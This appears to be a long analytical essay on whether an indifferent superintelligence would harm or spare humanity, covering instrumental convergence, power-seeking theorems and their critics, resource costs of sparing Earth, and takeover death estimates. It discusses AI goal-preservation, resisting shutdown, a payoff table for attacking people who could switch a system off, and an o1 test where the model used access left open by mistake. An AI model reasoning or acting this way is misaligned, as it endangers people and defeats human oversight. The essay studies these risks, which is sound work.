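*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) questioned whether the most capable systems would be agents pursuing goals in the world. Eric Drexler expected superintelligence to arrive as a growing collection of services that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. His favourite example was a superb translator, which would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives but would only turn one text into another. Drexler also quoted a remark by Shane Legg of DeepMind that the usual disaster scenarios assume "superintelligence without common sense", an assumption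 Drexler found a little strange. AI should become very good at predicting what people would object to, and he proposed that planning systems consult such predictions before acting.

That would help as long as the objections affected the system's decisions. Under rule A, the reservoir computer could predict every complaint from the village but would change its plans only for those that threatened its electricity.

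Drexler's forecast has partly held up. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes was a limited task of the kind he described, but it used roughly 10,000 agents. He never ruled out agents, and he acknowledged that a system trained to maximise money, with open-ended internet access and no checks, could lead to nasty scenarios.

Experiments are needed to find out what present training methods produce, and the reservoir example shows one reason why these experiments are difficult. Suppose the developers tested their computer only on reservoirs with nobody living nearby. Each plan would then get the same score under Rule A as under Rule B, so the computer would make the same choices under either rule, and the developers couldn't tell which one it had.

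### Would a great mind discover moral truth?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. One can build on this to argue that a superintelligence would discover moral truths, as it would discover mathematical ones, and then live by them. For this to protect us, four things have to be true:

1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would find them.
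3. A system that understood them would be moved to act on them.
4. Acting on them would be good for people.

Bostrom is willing to grant for the sake of argument that there are moral facts. He mainly disputes that understanding them leads to acting on them. The philosopher David Hume thought that a belief, even one about what is good, can't move anyone to act unless they also have some desire. If Hume was right, the reservoir computer could learn that flooding people's homes is wrong without being moved to avoid it, and use that knowledge mainly to predict protests.

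Hume's view is controversial, and Bostrom doesn't want to depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely good at planning without ever forming those beliefs, or work so differently from us that it has nothing resembling our beliefs and desires.

Yudkowsky's summary of the thesis is easier to refute than Bostrom's version, because it includes the claim that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging something to be right gives one some motivation to do it. Bostrom's version could be true even if internalism is true, since some motivation to do what is right may not be enough to make an agent do it.

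A moral realist might answer that anyone who can state a moral truth but isn't motivated by it hasn't fully understood it. Bostrom can also accept this, because he allows that an agent could reason perfectly about means and ends while lacking some other faculty that full rationality or full moral understanding requires.

To show that someone can be irrational and still plan well, Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but he points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. For example, he could book all his dental work years in advance, on Tuesdays and without anaesthetic. In the same way,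 philosophers might be right to call an indifferent superintelligence irrational, but that would not make us any safer.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks great intelligence guarantees good behaviour. It is weaker against the view that intelligence only makes good behaviour more likely, because Bostrom's alternatives are only possibilities. A moral realist can accept that they are all possible and still expect most superintelligences to find morality compelling.

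How reassuring this argument is depends on all four steps. Someone who gave each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 6% chance of holding. The last step also deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the moral truth were that the world should contain the happiest possible beings, a perfectly moral superintelligence might decide to replace us with something happier, even without being indifferent to us.

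### The hope that intelligence favours kindness

People can hope for a kind superintelligence without believing in moral facts. Craig Kaplan, an AI researcher, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that an intelligent entity becomes more thoughtful as it gets smarter. When Shapira asked about a killing machine much smarter than people, Kaplan replied that it would be smart enough to realise that killing everybody isn't a good purpose. He added that people don't wipe out all the flowers just because they can. He still puts the probability of doom at 10%.

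The comparison with flowers isn't very comforting. People leave flowers alone because they like them or have no use for the ground, but will pave over a meadow to build a car park. In the Riemann example, the machine kills everybody as a by-product of its plan, which seems stupid to us because we judge it by our own values.

Bostrom illustrates this mistake with Yudkowsky's example of old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and apparently didn't consider whether a giant insect would too.

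Humans are the cleverest animals we know of and can care greatly about others, which gives the optimists some evidence. But members of a social species have reasons to develop loyalty and care about their reputation, and a machine with a different history need not do either. Bostrom also thinks that we misjudge how varied minds can be because we have only met human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

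The same evidence can also suggest that skill and concern are connected. It may be hard to predict how people will behave without sharing some of their reactions, so a system that became very good at dealing with people might also develop a little concern for them. But the success of con artists suggests that this connection is weak at best. All our examples come from one planet and are related to one another, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern would apply to machines.

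An indifferent system would have difficulty reasoning its way into caring about people, because it would have to judge that change by the goals it has now. Suppose the reservoir computer considers replacing rule A with rule B. After the switch it would build the wall and generate 124 units of electricity instead of 200, so under rule A the switch is a bad idea. Bostrom argues on these grounds that agents will usually have a reason to keep their final goals. Even a machine free to set its own goals, like the one imagined in the Stellenbosch paper, would need some basis for choosing them.

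He allows for exceptions. If others could inspect an agent's goals and refused to make deals with it unless it valued keeping its promises, the agent might benefit from coming to value keeping them. People change their goals too. Someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have one, knowing they will come to value the child for its own sake.

A system that started out kind would also tend to stay kind, because it would tend to keep its final goals. A computer with rule B would reject a switch to rule A, because it would predict 300 flooded homes and a score of −100.

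## How indifference could harm people, or leave them alone

A superintelligence could ignore humans forever without harming them, provided nothing it did affected them. Brundage's grass counter, for example, needs only a yard and enough time. But Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even an AI with a harmless goal will do harm unless its designers take care. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, protecting their goals from modification, protecting themselves from harm, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

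Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is similar. If very different final goals call for some of the same means, we can guess part of what an intelligent agent will do without knowing what it ultimately wants. The clearest example is staying in existence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being destroyed even if it doesn't fear death.

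LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two exceptions to the thesis, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goal can take over. A bigger gap in the thesis is that it leaves open how many resources a system would seek. A reason to want more might lead it to buy another computer or to dismantle the planet, and only the latter would be a danger to people.

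### Energy, matter and heat

Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else comes from his *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a draft chapter for a book that was published in 2008. Taken literally, the remark makes the danger sound odder than it is, because our bodies would supply relatively little material. A cubic kilometre of ordinary rock weighs several times as much as all of humanity. We are much more vulnerable to losing the things we depend on, such as farmland, fresh water, breathable air and sunlight.

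Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that even an indifferent AI could have a reason to kill us, because living things store energy. He estimates from memory that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. He thinks even that small head start could be valuable to a system trying to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of range. The system could also kill us indirectly, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and letting the Earth freeze.

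Soares argues that a superintelligence wouldn't have to choose between the Earth and the far greater resources in the rest of the solar system. If its goal gives no weight to people, he says, it will use both the Sun and the Earth, as long as each yields more than harvesting it uses up.

Indifference therefore harms people in this way only if the system can take what they depend on and has a goal that more resources would always advance at least a little. The Earth's resources must also be worth the effort, the risk and the loss of whatever else the system could have done with its time.

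A superintelligence could harm us with its waste heat even if it took nothing from us. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines on the ground released another 12,000 terawatts, from nuclear fusion or from sunlight beamed down from space, the planet would have to warm by 6 or 7°C to radiate it away, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice. That is about 600 times our present energy use, but an economy of machines that doubled its energy use every year would reach it in under ten years.

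Pollution works the same way. Machines don't breathe, and oxygen rusts steel, so a system that ran factories everywhere might have no use for the atmosphere we need. Heat or pollution would kill us only if the system did an enormous amount of its work on Earth and lost little or nothing as conditions got worse. A system that moved its industry into space early would do much less of this harm.

### Removing people who might interfere

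An indifferent system might also attack people because they could switch it off. Whether attacking makes sense for the system depends on how dangerous people are to it and how dangerous attacking them would be. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the system scores 100 if it can pursue its goal undisturbed and 0 if people stop it.

| The system's position | Chance people stop it if it leaves them alone | Chance an attack fails and people stop it | Score for leaving them alone | Score for attacking |
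| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 10% | 50% | 90 | 50 |
| Strong | 5% | 1% | 95 | 99 |
| Overwhelming | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.99 | 99.9 |

The weak system waits, and the strong one attacks. The overwhelmingly strong one could win easily but has little to gain from attacking, because people are less of a threat to it. So on these numbers, the most dangerous period is when a system can defeat people but still has good reason to fear them.

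Soares responds that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could be a serious rival even to a system that had nothing to fear from human weapons. In the table, this would keep the system's risk from leaving people alone from falling close to zero. He thinks it would probably be easier for the system to destroy humanity than to protect everything it owns against whatever people build next.

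This is his best argument for deliberate removal, but it's an argument for stopping people from building superintelligences, and killing people is only one way to do that. A system able to kill everyone could presumably also seize the factories that make advanced chips and watch for new ones. People would be alive but no longer in charge. The argument leads to extinction only if killing people takes fewer resources or is more reliable than supervising them, and only if the system no longer needs human workers to run its power stations and repair its machines.

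### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Sceptics have long suspected that these stories project human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics to try to settle part of this question. Their agents live in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always acts to get the most reward over time, and the model gives it no instinct for survival.

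A small example shows how survival becomes useful anyway. An agent stands between two doors. The first leads to a state called "off", which the agent can never leave. The second leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the agent can settle in any of them. The four possible endings have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the agent cares only about where it ends up.

There are 24 ways to assign those rewards to the four endings. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so three quarters of the possible agents avoid shutdown. With 99 rooms, 99% would avoid it. None of these agents cares about staying on for its own sake. Most avoid shutdown because most of the endings are rooms, so the one with the highest reward is usually a room.

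Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

The average is over possible reward functions. V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

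The main results generalise the example. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards. When the two sets of options lie down separate paths, the path with more options also tends to be optimal. "Most" here means that, whatever the rewards are, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. A further result is that agents that maximise their average reward in the very long run tend not to end up in any given dead end, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, a living player can still reach thousands of endings, so most ways of scoring the game would make it optimal to avoid dying immediately.

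The proof doesn't show that an AI would take over the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking agents will disempower anyone else. Unlike any real system, their agents act perfectly and see the whole state of their world. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, whereas the theorem counts good and bad ones alike.

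### Where the theorem's critics think it falls short

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than Bostrom's thesis. The claim would have to be that many kinds of intelligent agent would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad distinguishes wanting some power from wanting that much. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

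Thorstad is right that this is a stronger claim. But the bank example works because he isn't indifferent. Without his concern for others, the main things keeping him honest would be the risk of prison and the effort involved, and neither would deter a superintelligence that expected to win. So his argument does more to challenge the prediction that AI will be indifferent than to show that an indifferent AI would be safe.

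Thorstad also challenges that prediction directly. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave every living person tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that a model needn't misunderstand such an instruction in the way older stories assumed. But one reply to a hypothetical question is very weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power.

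In one of his objections to the theorem, Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave, and where it can only do something harmless like counting sheep. In the two-door example, nine sheep-counting states and three rooms would make twelve possible endings, and three quarters of the possible agents would now choose Dreamland. If we believe the counting argument, we could make AI much safer by adding pointless options to shutdown. But if we think a sensible agent would treat the nine nearly identical states as one, we shouldn't have drawn conclusions from the number of rooms either.

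This seems to me a serious problem for reading probabilities off the theorem, though it doesn't touch Russell's simpler point about coffee. 

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by rearranging its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't just luck that these values aren't swapped. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, many more of the rearrangements favour crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. The same applies to an AI whose developers trained it, even imperfectly, towards particular values.

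Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. For any two options considered on their own, he shows that an agent with randomly chosen desires is equally likely to prefer either. In more structured choices, the agent tends to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no tendency to gather resources or improve itself, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

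The first tendency could still harm people, since they are unpredictable and removing them would leave less to chance. But Thorstad notes Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The general result doesn't determine which effect would be larger. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments first need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the chance of success is enough, then a spare penny promotes the goal of making paperclips, as does a spare paperclip factory.

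Christian Tarsney offers a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results, and proves that power in this sense is useful for most goals. For instance, if an agent could stay alive, do nothing, and get whatever would have followed its death, then survival can't reduce its options. But he notes that many options can't be ranked by power until we know something about the agent's goals.

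An agent faces four possible outcomes and can take one of two offers. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving equal chances of the other three. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster takes the first offer, which is certain to satisfy it, while the second would give it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes takes the second offer, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Which offer gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

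This difficulty matters much less if an agent could gain absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goals, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He adds that an agent might still decline if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt would set back its goals too much. In a world of many competing AIs where nobody can get close to total control, the thesis might predict rather little. It applies much better to a single superintelligence with a good chance of taking over, which is also the case that worries people most.

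### The case for being left alone

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, expects AIs to go to space, where most of the resources are, and to pay people little attention. Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian technology entrepreneur who describes himself as an amateur on the subject, makes a similar argument. He observes that species mostly come into conflict when they compete for the same things, and thinks a superintelligence would want different things from us. Polar cold is good for cooling computers, a vacuum is good for making electronics, and sunlight in space is strong and constant. A superintelligence that doesn't die could easily spend several hundred years traveling to another star. It could also live in deserts, in the deep ocean or off the planet, and would have no more reason to hunt us than we have to hunt insects in a forest.

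Yudkowsky replied that a paperclip maximizer always prefers one more paperclip, however many it has already made elsewhere, so it would have reason to use the Earth even if the Earth weren't an especially good place to make them. The writer James Barrat objected that machines need energy and materials just as we do, and might even want our money.

Svedic's argument still holds against the first reply if the system's goal has a limit that it can reach, or if leaving the Earth alone saves it more than it loses. He is also right that a machine built for space would compete with us less than another animal would. But a superintelligence will presumably start out in data centres on Earth, connected to our power grid. It will have to build its rockets and first factories from resources on Earth, while people can still interfere. Even if space is the better home in the long run, we can't infer from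 that how it would behave before it left.

A more rational being might not avoid the wars and environmental destruction that people cause. Polluting the planet is foolish for us because we live on it, but it might be sensible for a system that plans to leave or that runs well at 60°C.

### Ants, gorillas and horses

The comparison with ants supports both possibilities. People rarely hate ants or even think about them, yet builders pour concrete over their nests. But ants still thrive in a world dominated by people, which suggests that a species can live alongside a far cleverer one that barely notices it.

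But ants thrive largely for reasons that may not apply to us. They are tiny and live in places we don't use, and exterminating them all would be extremely expensive. We also need roughly the same air, climate and soil as they do, so we keep the world habitable for ants when we look after ourselves, but machines might not need any of these things.

The comparison with ants also fails because ants didn't build us and can't build rivals to us. If we build a superintelligence, we get to influence its goals. But we might also be able to build a rival to it, which makes us a threat it might not ignore.

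Bostrom prefers a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. This illustrates lost control better, because gorillas are large animals that need land people also want, and they have suffered from forest clearance and hunting even though few people wish them ill. But a fair number of people go to some trouble to protect gorillas, so the comparison illustrates indifference less well. Bostrom also notes that, unlike gorillas, we get to build our successors, though he thinks we would probably have only one chance, because a hostile superintelligence wouldn't let us replace it or change its goals.

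The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car made them less useful, and Soares thinks the horses that remain are here because people like having them around. People could at first offer a superintelligence labour and trade, which ants can't offer us. Soares expects this to protect people only until the superintelligence could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. That requires technology far beyond what a system merely better than us at office work would have, so trade could protect people for a long time.

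In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had been in charge of designing humans and had managed to make them follow the aims the ants set. Through seven short "memoirs" by people who serve ant colonies, he asks whether any version of this would turn out well by the ants' own standards.

In the first memoir, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, and when the colonies start dying they aren't especially troubled. The second group gets satisfaction from killing anteaters, so it breeds anteaters on vast farms and releases them next to the nests. Other groups discover the fungus that is killing the ants. One is allowed only to give the ants information, which they can't understand. Another is allowed to take only actions the ants would recognise, so it can lead infected ants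 away but can't use an antifungal drug.

Later versions avoid these failures but have other problems. In the sixth, people fill the galaxy with laboratories for protecting the ants, but they treat the anthill as sacred and so can never take ants to other planets or improve their homes. In the seventh, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and ends up sending some ants away at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want in such cases, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant.

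He concludes that most current ideas for aligning AI wouldn't work well for a system as far above us as we are above ants, even if it obeyed. He suspects that many researchers have a more modest system in mind, such as one that is much better than people at engineering but still has large gaps in its understanding. He thinks such a system could also be an existential threat, and that working on controlling it makes sense.

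The memoirs depend heavily on the ants' inability to understand anything that is going on. Conitzer considers the reply that people, with language, culture and help from AI, might be able to follow almost anything given enough time, and says he can't see how we could be confident of that. Unlike his ants, though, people can sometimes check work they couldn't have done and don't fully understand. An ant can't test an antifungal drug, but if a superintelligence offered people a cure they didn't understand, they could at least insist on a trial, as long as the system still had some reason to wait for the result.

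## What it would cost a superintelligence to spare humanity

Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so a superintelligence that could use all the rest might lose almost nothing by leaving us our planet. But it would still need some reason to accept even that small loss.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches us, it has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of about 150 billion metres. Earth has a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres and blocks a disc-shaped patch of that sphere. Its share of the sunlight is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

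πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, but left a gap to keep Earth lit, would give up one part in 2.2 billion of its energy.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. That is the same share of Arnault's $170 billion as Earth's share of the Sun's light, and he won't give it to you even though he could easily afford it. Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system hardly matters, in reply to people who want faster AI development and claim that its size will keep Earth safe. A system that didn't care about us would take the extra energy, however little it was, and one that wanted us alive could keep us alive even in a small solar system.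 Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing our food takes hundreds of times more, but that is still a small part of Earth's sunlight.

Readers objected to the comparison in the comments on another copy of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times as much as $77. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point, because Arnault chose which causes to give to, and he doesn't have nearly enough money to spend $77 on everything he could. Another reader suggested a fairer comparison. Suppose you own a company that makes $77 a year, and Arnault seizes it and makes it huge. You then ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. This seems a much more reasonable request, since people would be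 asking to keep something they already have, but it would only persuade someone with at least a little sense of fairness.

Leaving a gap wouldn't be enough to keep Earth habitable, either. One of the same readers noted that the collectors would give off their waste heat as infrared light, and by default Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now gets in sunlight. Doubling the incoming energy would warm the planet by about 50°C, so the system would have to direct the heat away or shield us from it.

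*On Eating the Sun* (2025) describes a more drastic possibility, that a superintelligence might take the Sun apart for its material and energy. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us, so leaving it alone would mean giving up nearly everything in the solar system. However, the system could take the Sun apart and still spare us by lighting the Earth artificially. With perfectly efficient lamps powered by hydrogen fusion, this would use about 9 million tonnes of hydrogen a year, and a billion years of daylight would take about four trillionths of the Sun's mass. Sparing us would still require only a tiny share of the system's resources, but it would have to do so deliberately.

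### Weighing survival against resources

A simple model shows how much concern would be enough. Suppose a system gives human survival a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and gives the share of available resources it uses the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. Sparing people costs it a fraction *c* of those resources. If it spares them, it scores *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*). If it doesn't, it scores 1 − *w*. So it spares people if

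w ÷ (1 − w) > c

When *w* is small, this is nearly the same as *w* > *c*.

| Resources the system counts | What sparing people costs it | *c* | Smallest *w* that saves people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth only | Half the planet | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Earth only | A tenth of the planet | 1/10 | 1/11 |
| All the Sun's light | Earth's sunlight | 1 in 2.2 billion | About 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Everything it could ever reach | A month's delay | About 1 in 60 billion | About 1 in 60 billion |

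The last row assumes that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable resources out of range each year, which is roughly the right order of magnitude.

A system with a *w* of one in a million would therefore spare us if it already commanded the solar system, but not if it had only Earth and counted only its current resources. We might not survive until its resources grew large enough for it to spare us.

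A patient system that was sure of reaching space would count the resources it expected to have eventually, even while it was confined to Earth, so the last row of the table would apply. The greater danger comes from a system that is impatient or could still lose. If sparing people raised its chance of losing everything by one percentage point, *c* would be 0.01, which is 22 million times the figure for the sunlight.

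### Whether it would want the last scrap of energy

The model assumes that more resources always help. For a system with a goal it could fully achieve, *c* could fall to zero.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies would settle for an AI that left people alone. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found access that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that revealed the text.

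This is good evidence that the model kept looking for ways to finish its task, but weaker evidence about what a system would want once it had finished. One reader offered HexHex as a counterexample. This program learned to play the board game Hex by maximising its chance of winning. Once a win is certain, it often doesn't take the quickest route. Its developers tried penalising slow wins, but this either had no effect or made it play worse.

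Yudkowsky's more general argument is that a lazy system might find it easiest to build an energetic one to do its work, and the energetic one might not be satisfied with as little. That is possible, but a lazy system that cared about the side effects would have a reason to build a lazy helper. His commercial argument seems stronger, though companies want AI that works hard on their customers' problems, which isn't quite the same as AI that wants all the sunlight.

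### Whether a little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made the best-known case that a little concern for humans would be enough for an AI to spare them. He was responding to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which argues that a completely indifferent AI would destroy all life on Earth. Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thought the main disadvantage of keeping the planet habitable would be a delay in industrial growth, probably of about a month. If the gain is that small, even a very slight preference about whether people live or die would outweigh it.

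A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on many things they barely care about. Christiano thinks we would happily spend much more to treat fictional characters well or respect gods we're fairly sure don't exist.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024) collects more of this debate, including Christiano's estimate that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. If the one intelligent species we know of does this, he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. An AI that wanted many different things would also be more likely to want, at least a little, to help weaker creatures.

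One objection is that we single out kindness only because we happen to have it, which would be the same mistake as concluding that AIs will like art because we do. Christiano thinks the comparison is fair because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to them, although the comparison still rests on a single example.

The first of Soares's two main replies was that his post was about an AI with no concern for people at all. In the model, *w* is then exactly zero, and the system won't spare us if doing so means giving up anything. Christiano can accept this, since his claim is that *w* probably isn't zero. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed with Christiano almost entirely. He added that an AI civilisation would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every living person, which weakens Soares's argument that an AI would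 have to kill us to stop us building a rival.

Soares's second reply is harder to answer. He accepts that an AI willing to devote a trillionth of its resources to us in exactly the right way would give us a decent chance of a good future, but he expects an AI that cared about us slightly to care in a distorted way. He says he might pay $5 for all the fish in the world to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, an AI slightly fond of something like people might prefer to remake us rather than give us what we want.

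The model can include a system that prefers redesigned people to existing ones. Suppose that keeping people as they are achieves 60% of the system's goals for humanity, while replacing them with redesigned people achieves 100%. If both options take almost no resources, the system chooses the redesigned people. Reducing the resources needed to keep us as we are doesn't help, because replacing us also takes very few.

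Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes noticing when the creatures you're trying to help hate what you're doing, and trying something else. This works if the system cares about what people want, but not if it cares about something they merely happen to provide, such as conversation or smiling faces. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised the worse possibility that an AI with a trillionth part of kindness might also have a trillionth part of cruelty. If a small preference can decide what happens to us because acting on it takes few resources, a small cruel preference can too.

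Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly sides with Christiano. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that preserving Earth would probably cost less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would cost less, and keeping only computer copies of their minds might cost around a trillionth. But he lists three ways that slight concern could fail to save us:

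- The AI is so impatient that even a month's delay seems expensive.
- Several AIs are racing to expand, and any that slowed down for our sake would lose a large share of the resources to the others.
- The AI never gets around to it, just as people and organisations rarely get around to their very smallest priorities.

Slight concern for humans may not grow in proportion to an AI's resources. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. It would give up 8 million stars to save 8 billion people. But if 10²⁰ stars are within reach, a month's delay would lose it more than a billion of them, so it would kill everyone to avoid the delay, even though it would have given up one planet's sunlight to spare them. Christiano's argument therefore requires concern that grows with the AI's wealth, or at least a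 very large fixed amount of it. Many people do give more as they get richer, but the model assumes an AI would too, because it scores resources as a share of the total.

### Trade and the cost of staying alive

Even an indifferent superintelligence might keep humans alive if we had something to trade. People who find this reassuring often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries.

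| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia could make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania could make 45 hot dogs, and they could swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia would then work 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both countries would gain, even though Freedonia is faster at making hot dogs and buns.

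The example assumes the Sylvanians can afford to stay alive. Suppose a person could produce goods worth $3 a day alone but earns $5 a day by working for machines. If food and heating cost $4 a day, the extra $2 keeps this person alive. But if the machines bid for the same land and energy and push the cost up to $20, the person starves despite the gain from trade. Yudkowsky makes the same point about horses, whose work isn't always worth the hay they need. He adds that Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but that taking their land was sometimes more profitable.

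Owning property would protect people better than working. Someone who owned a field could rent it to machines at the new high price and buy plenty of food. One critic of Yudkowsky's essay expects something like this, because people will create AIs within an existing system of laws and property. The critic notes that most countries with tiny armies don't get invaded, and that war usually costs more than trade even for the stronger side.

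Another reader replied that if AIs produced everything and people lived on rents and taxes, the AIs would all gain by agreeing to stop paying them. This reader doubted that superintelligences would find it hard to agree. An AI might hesitate to weaken property rights that protect it from stronger AIs, but that gives people little security, because the AI could support a rule that protected only AIs.

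In the model, the value of trading with people reduces *c*. While the system still needs people to run power stations and make chips, *c* may be negative, in which case even a system with no concern for us would keep us alive for its own benefit. Once robots can do that work, *c* becomes positive, and it could be large if the system is still competing with us for Earth or afraid of being stopped. It becomes tiny if the system is secure and has the resources of space. Trade therefore protects us best at the beginning and slight concern at the end, but we might have neither protection in between.

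### How many people would die in a takeover

These arguments lead to very different estimates of how many people would die if AIs took over. In his 2023 comments, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought a completely indifferent AI killing us for resources was possible but less likely than three other causes. AIs might take resources that people need in order to win a war with each other, a fairly weak AI might kill people to secure its takeover, or an AI might want something incompatible with our survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

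If AIs seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions, Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die on average, and puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. These figures don't measure how likely a takeover is. He counts as deaths some outcomes that others might not, such as an AI copying people's minds onto computers against their will.

He considers three causes:

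- **Industrial growth:** He puts the chance that this kills a large share of humanity at 25%, and the chance that it causes extinction at 15%.
- **The takeover itself:** If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects fighting, failed attempts and efforts to hold on to power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
- **A wish to kill people or change them drastically:** He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

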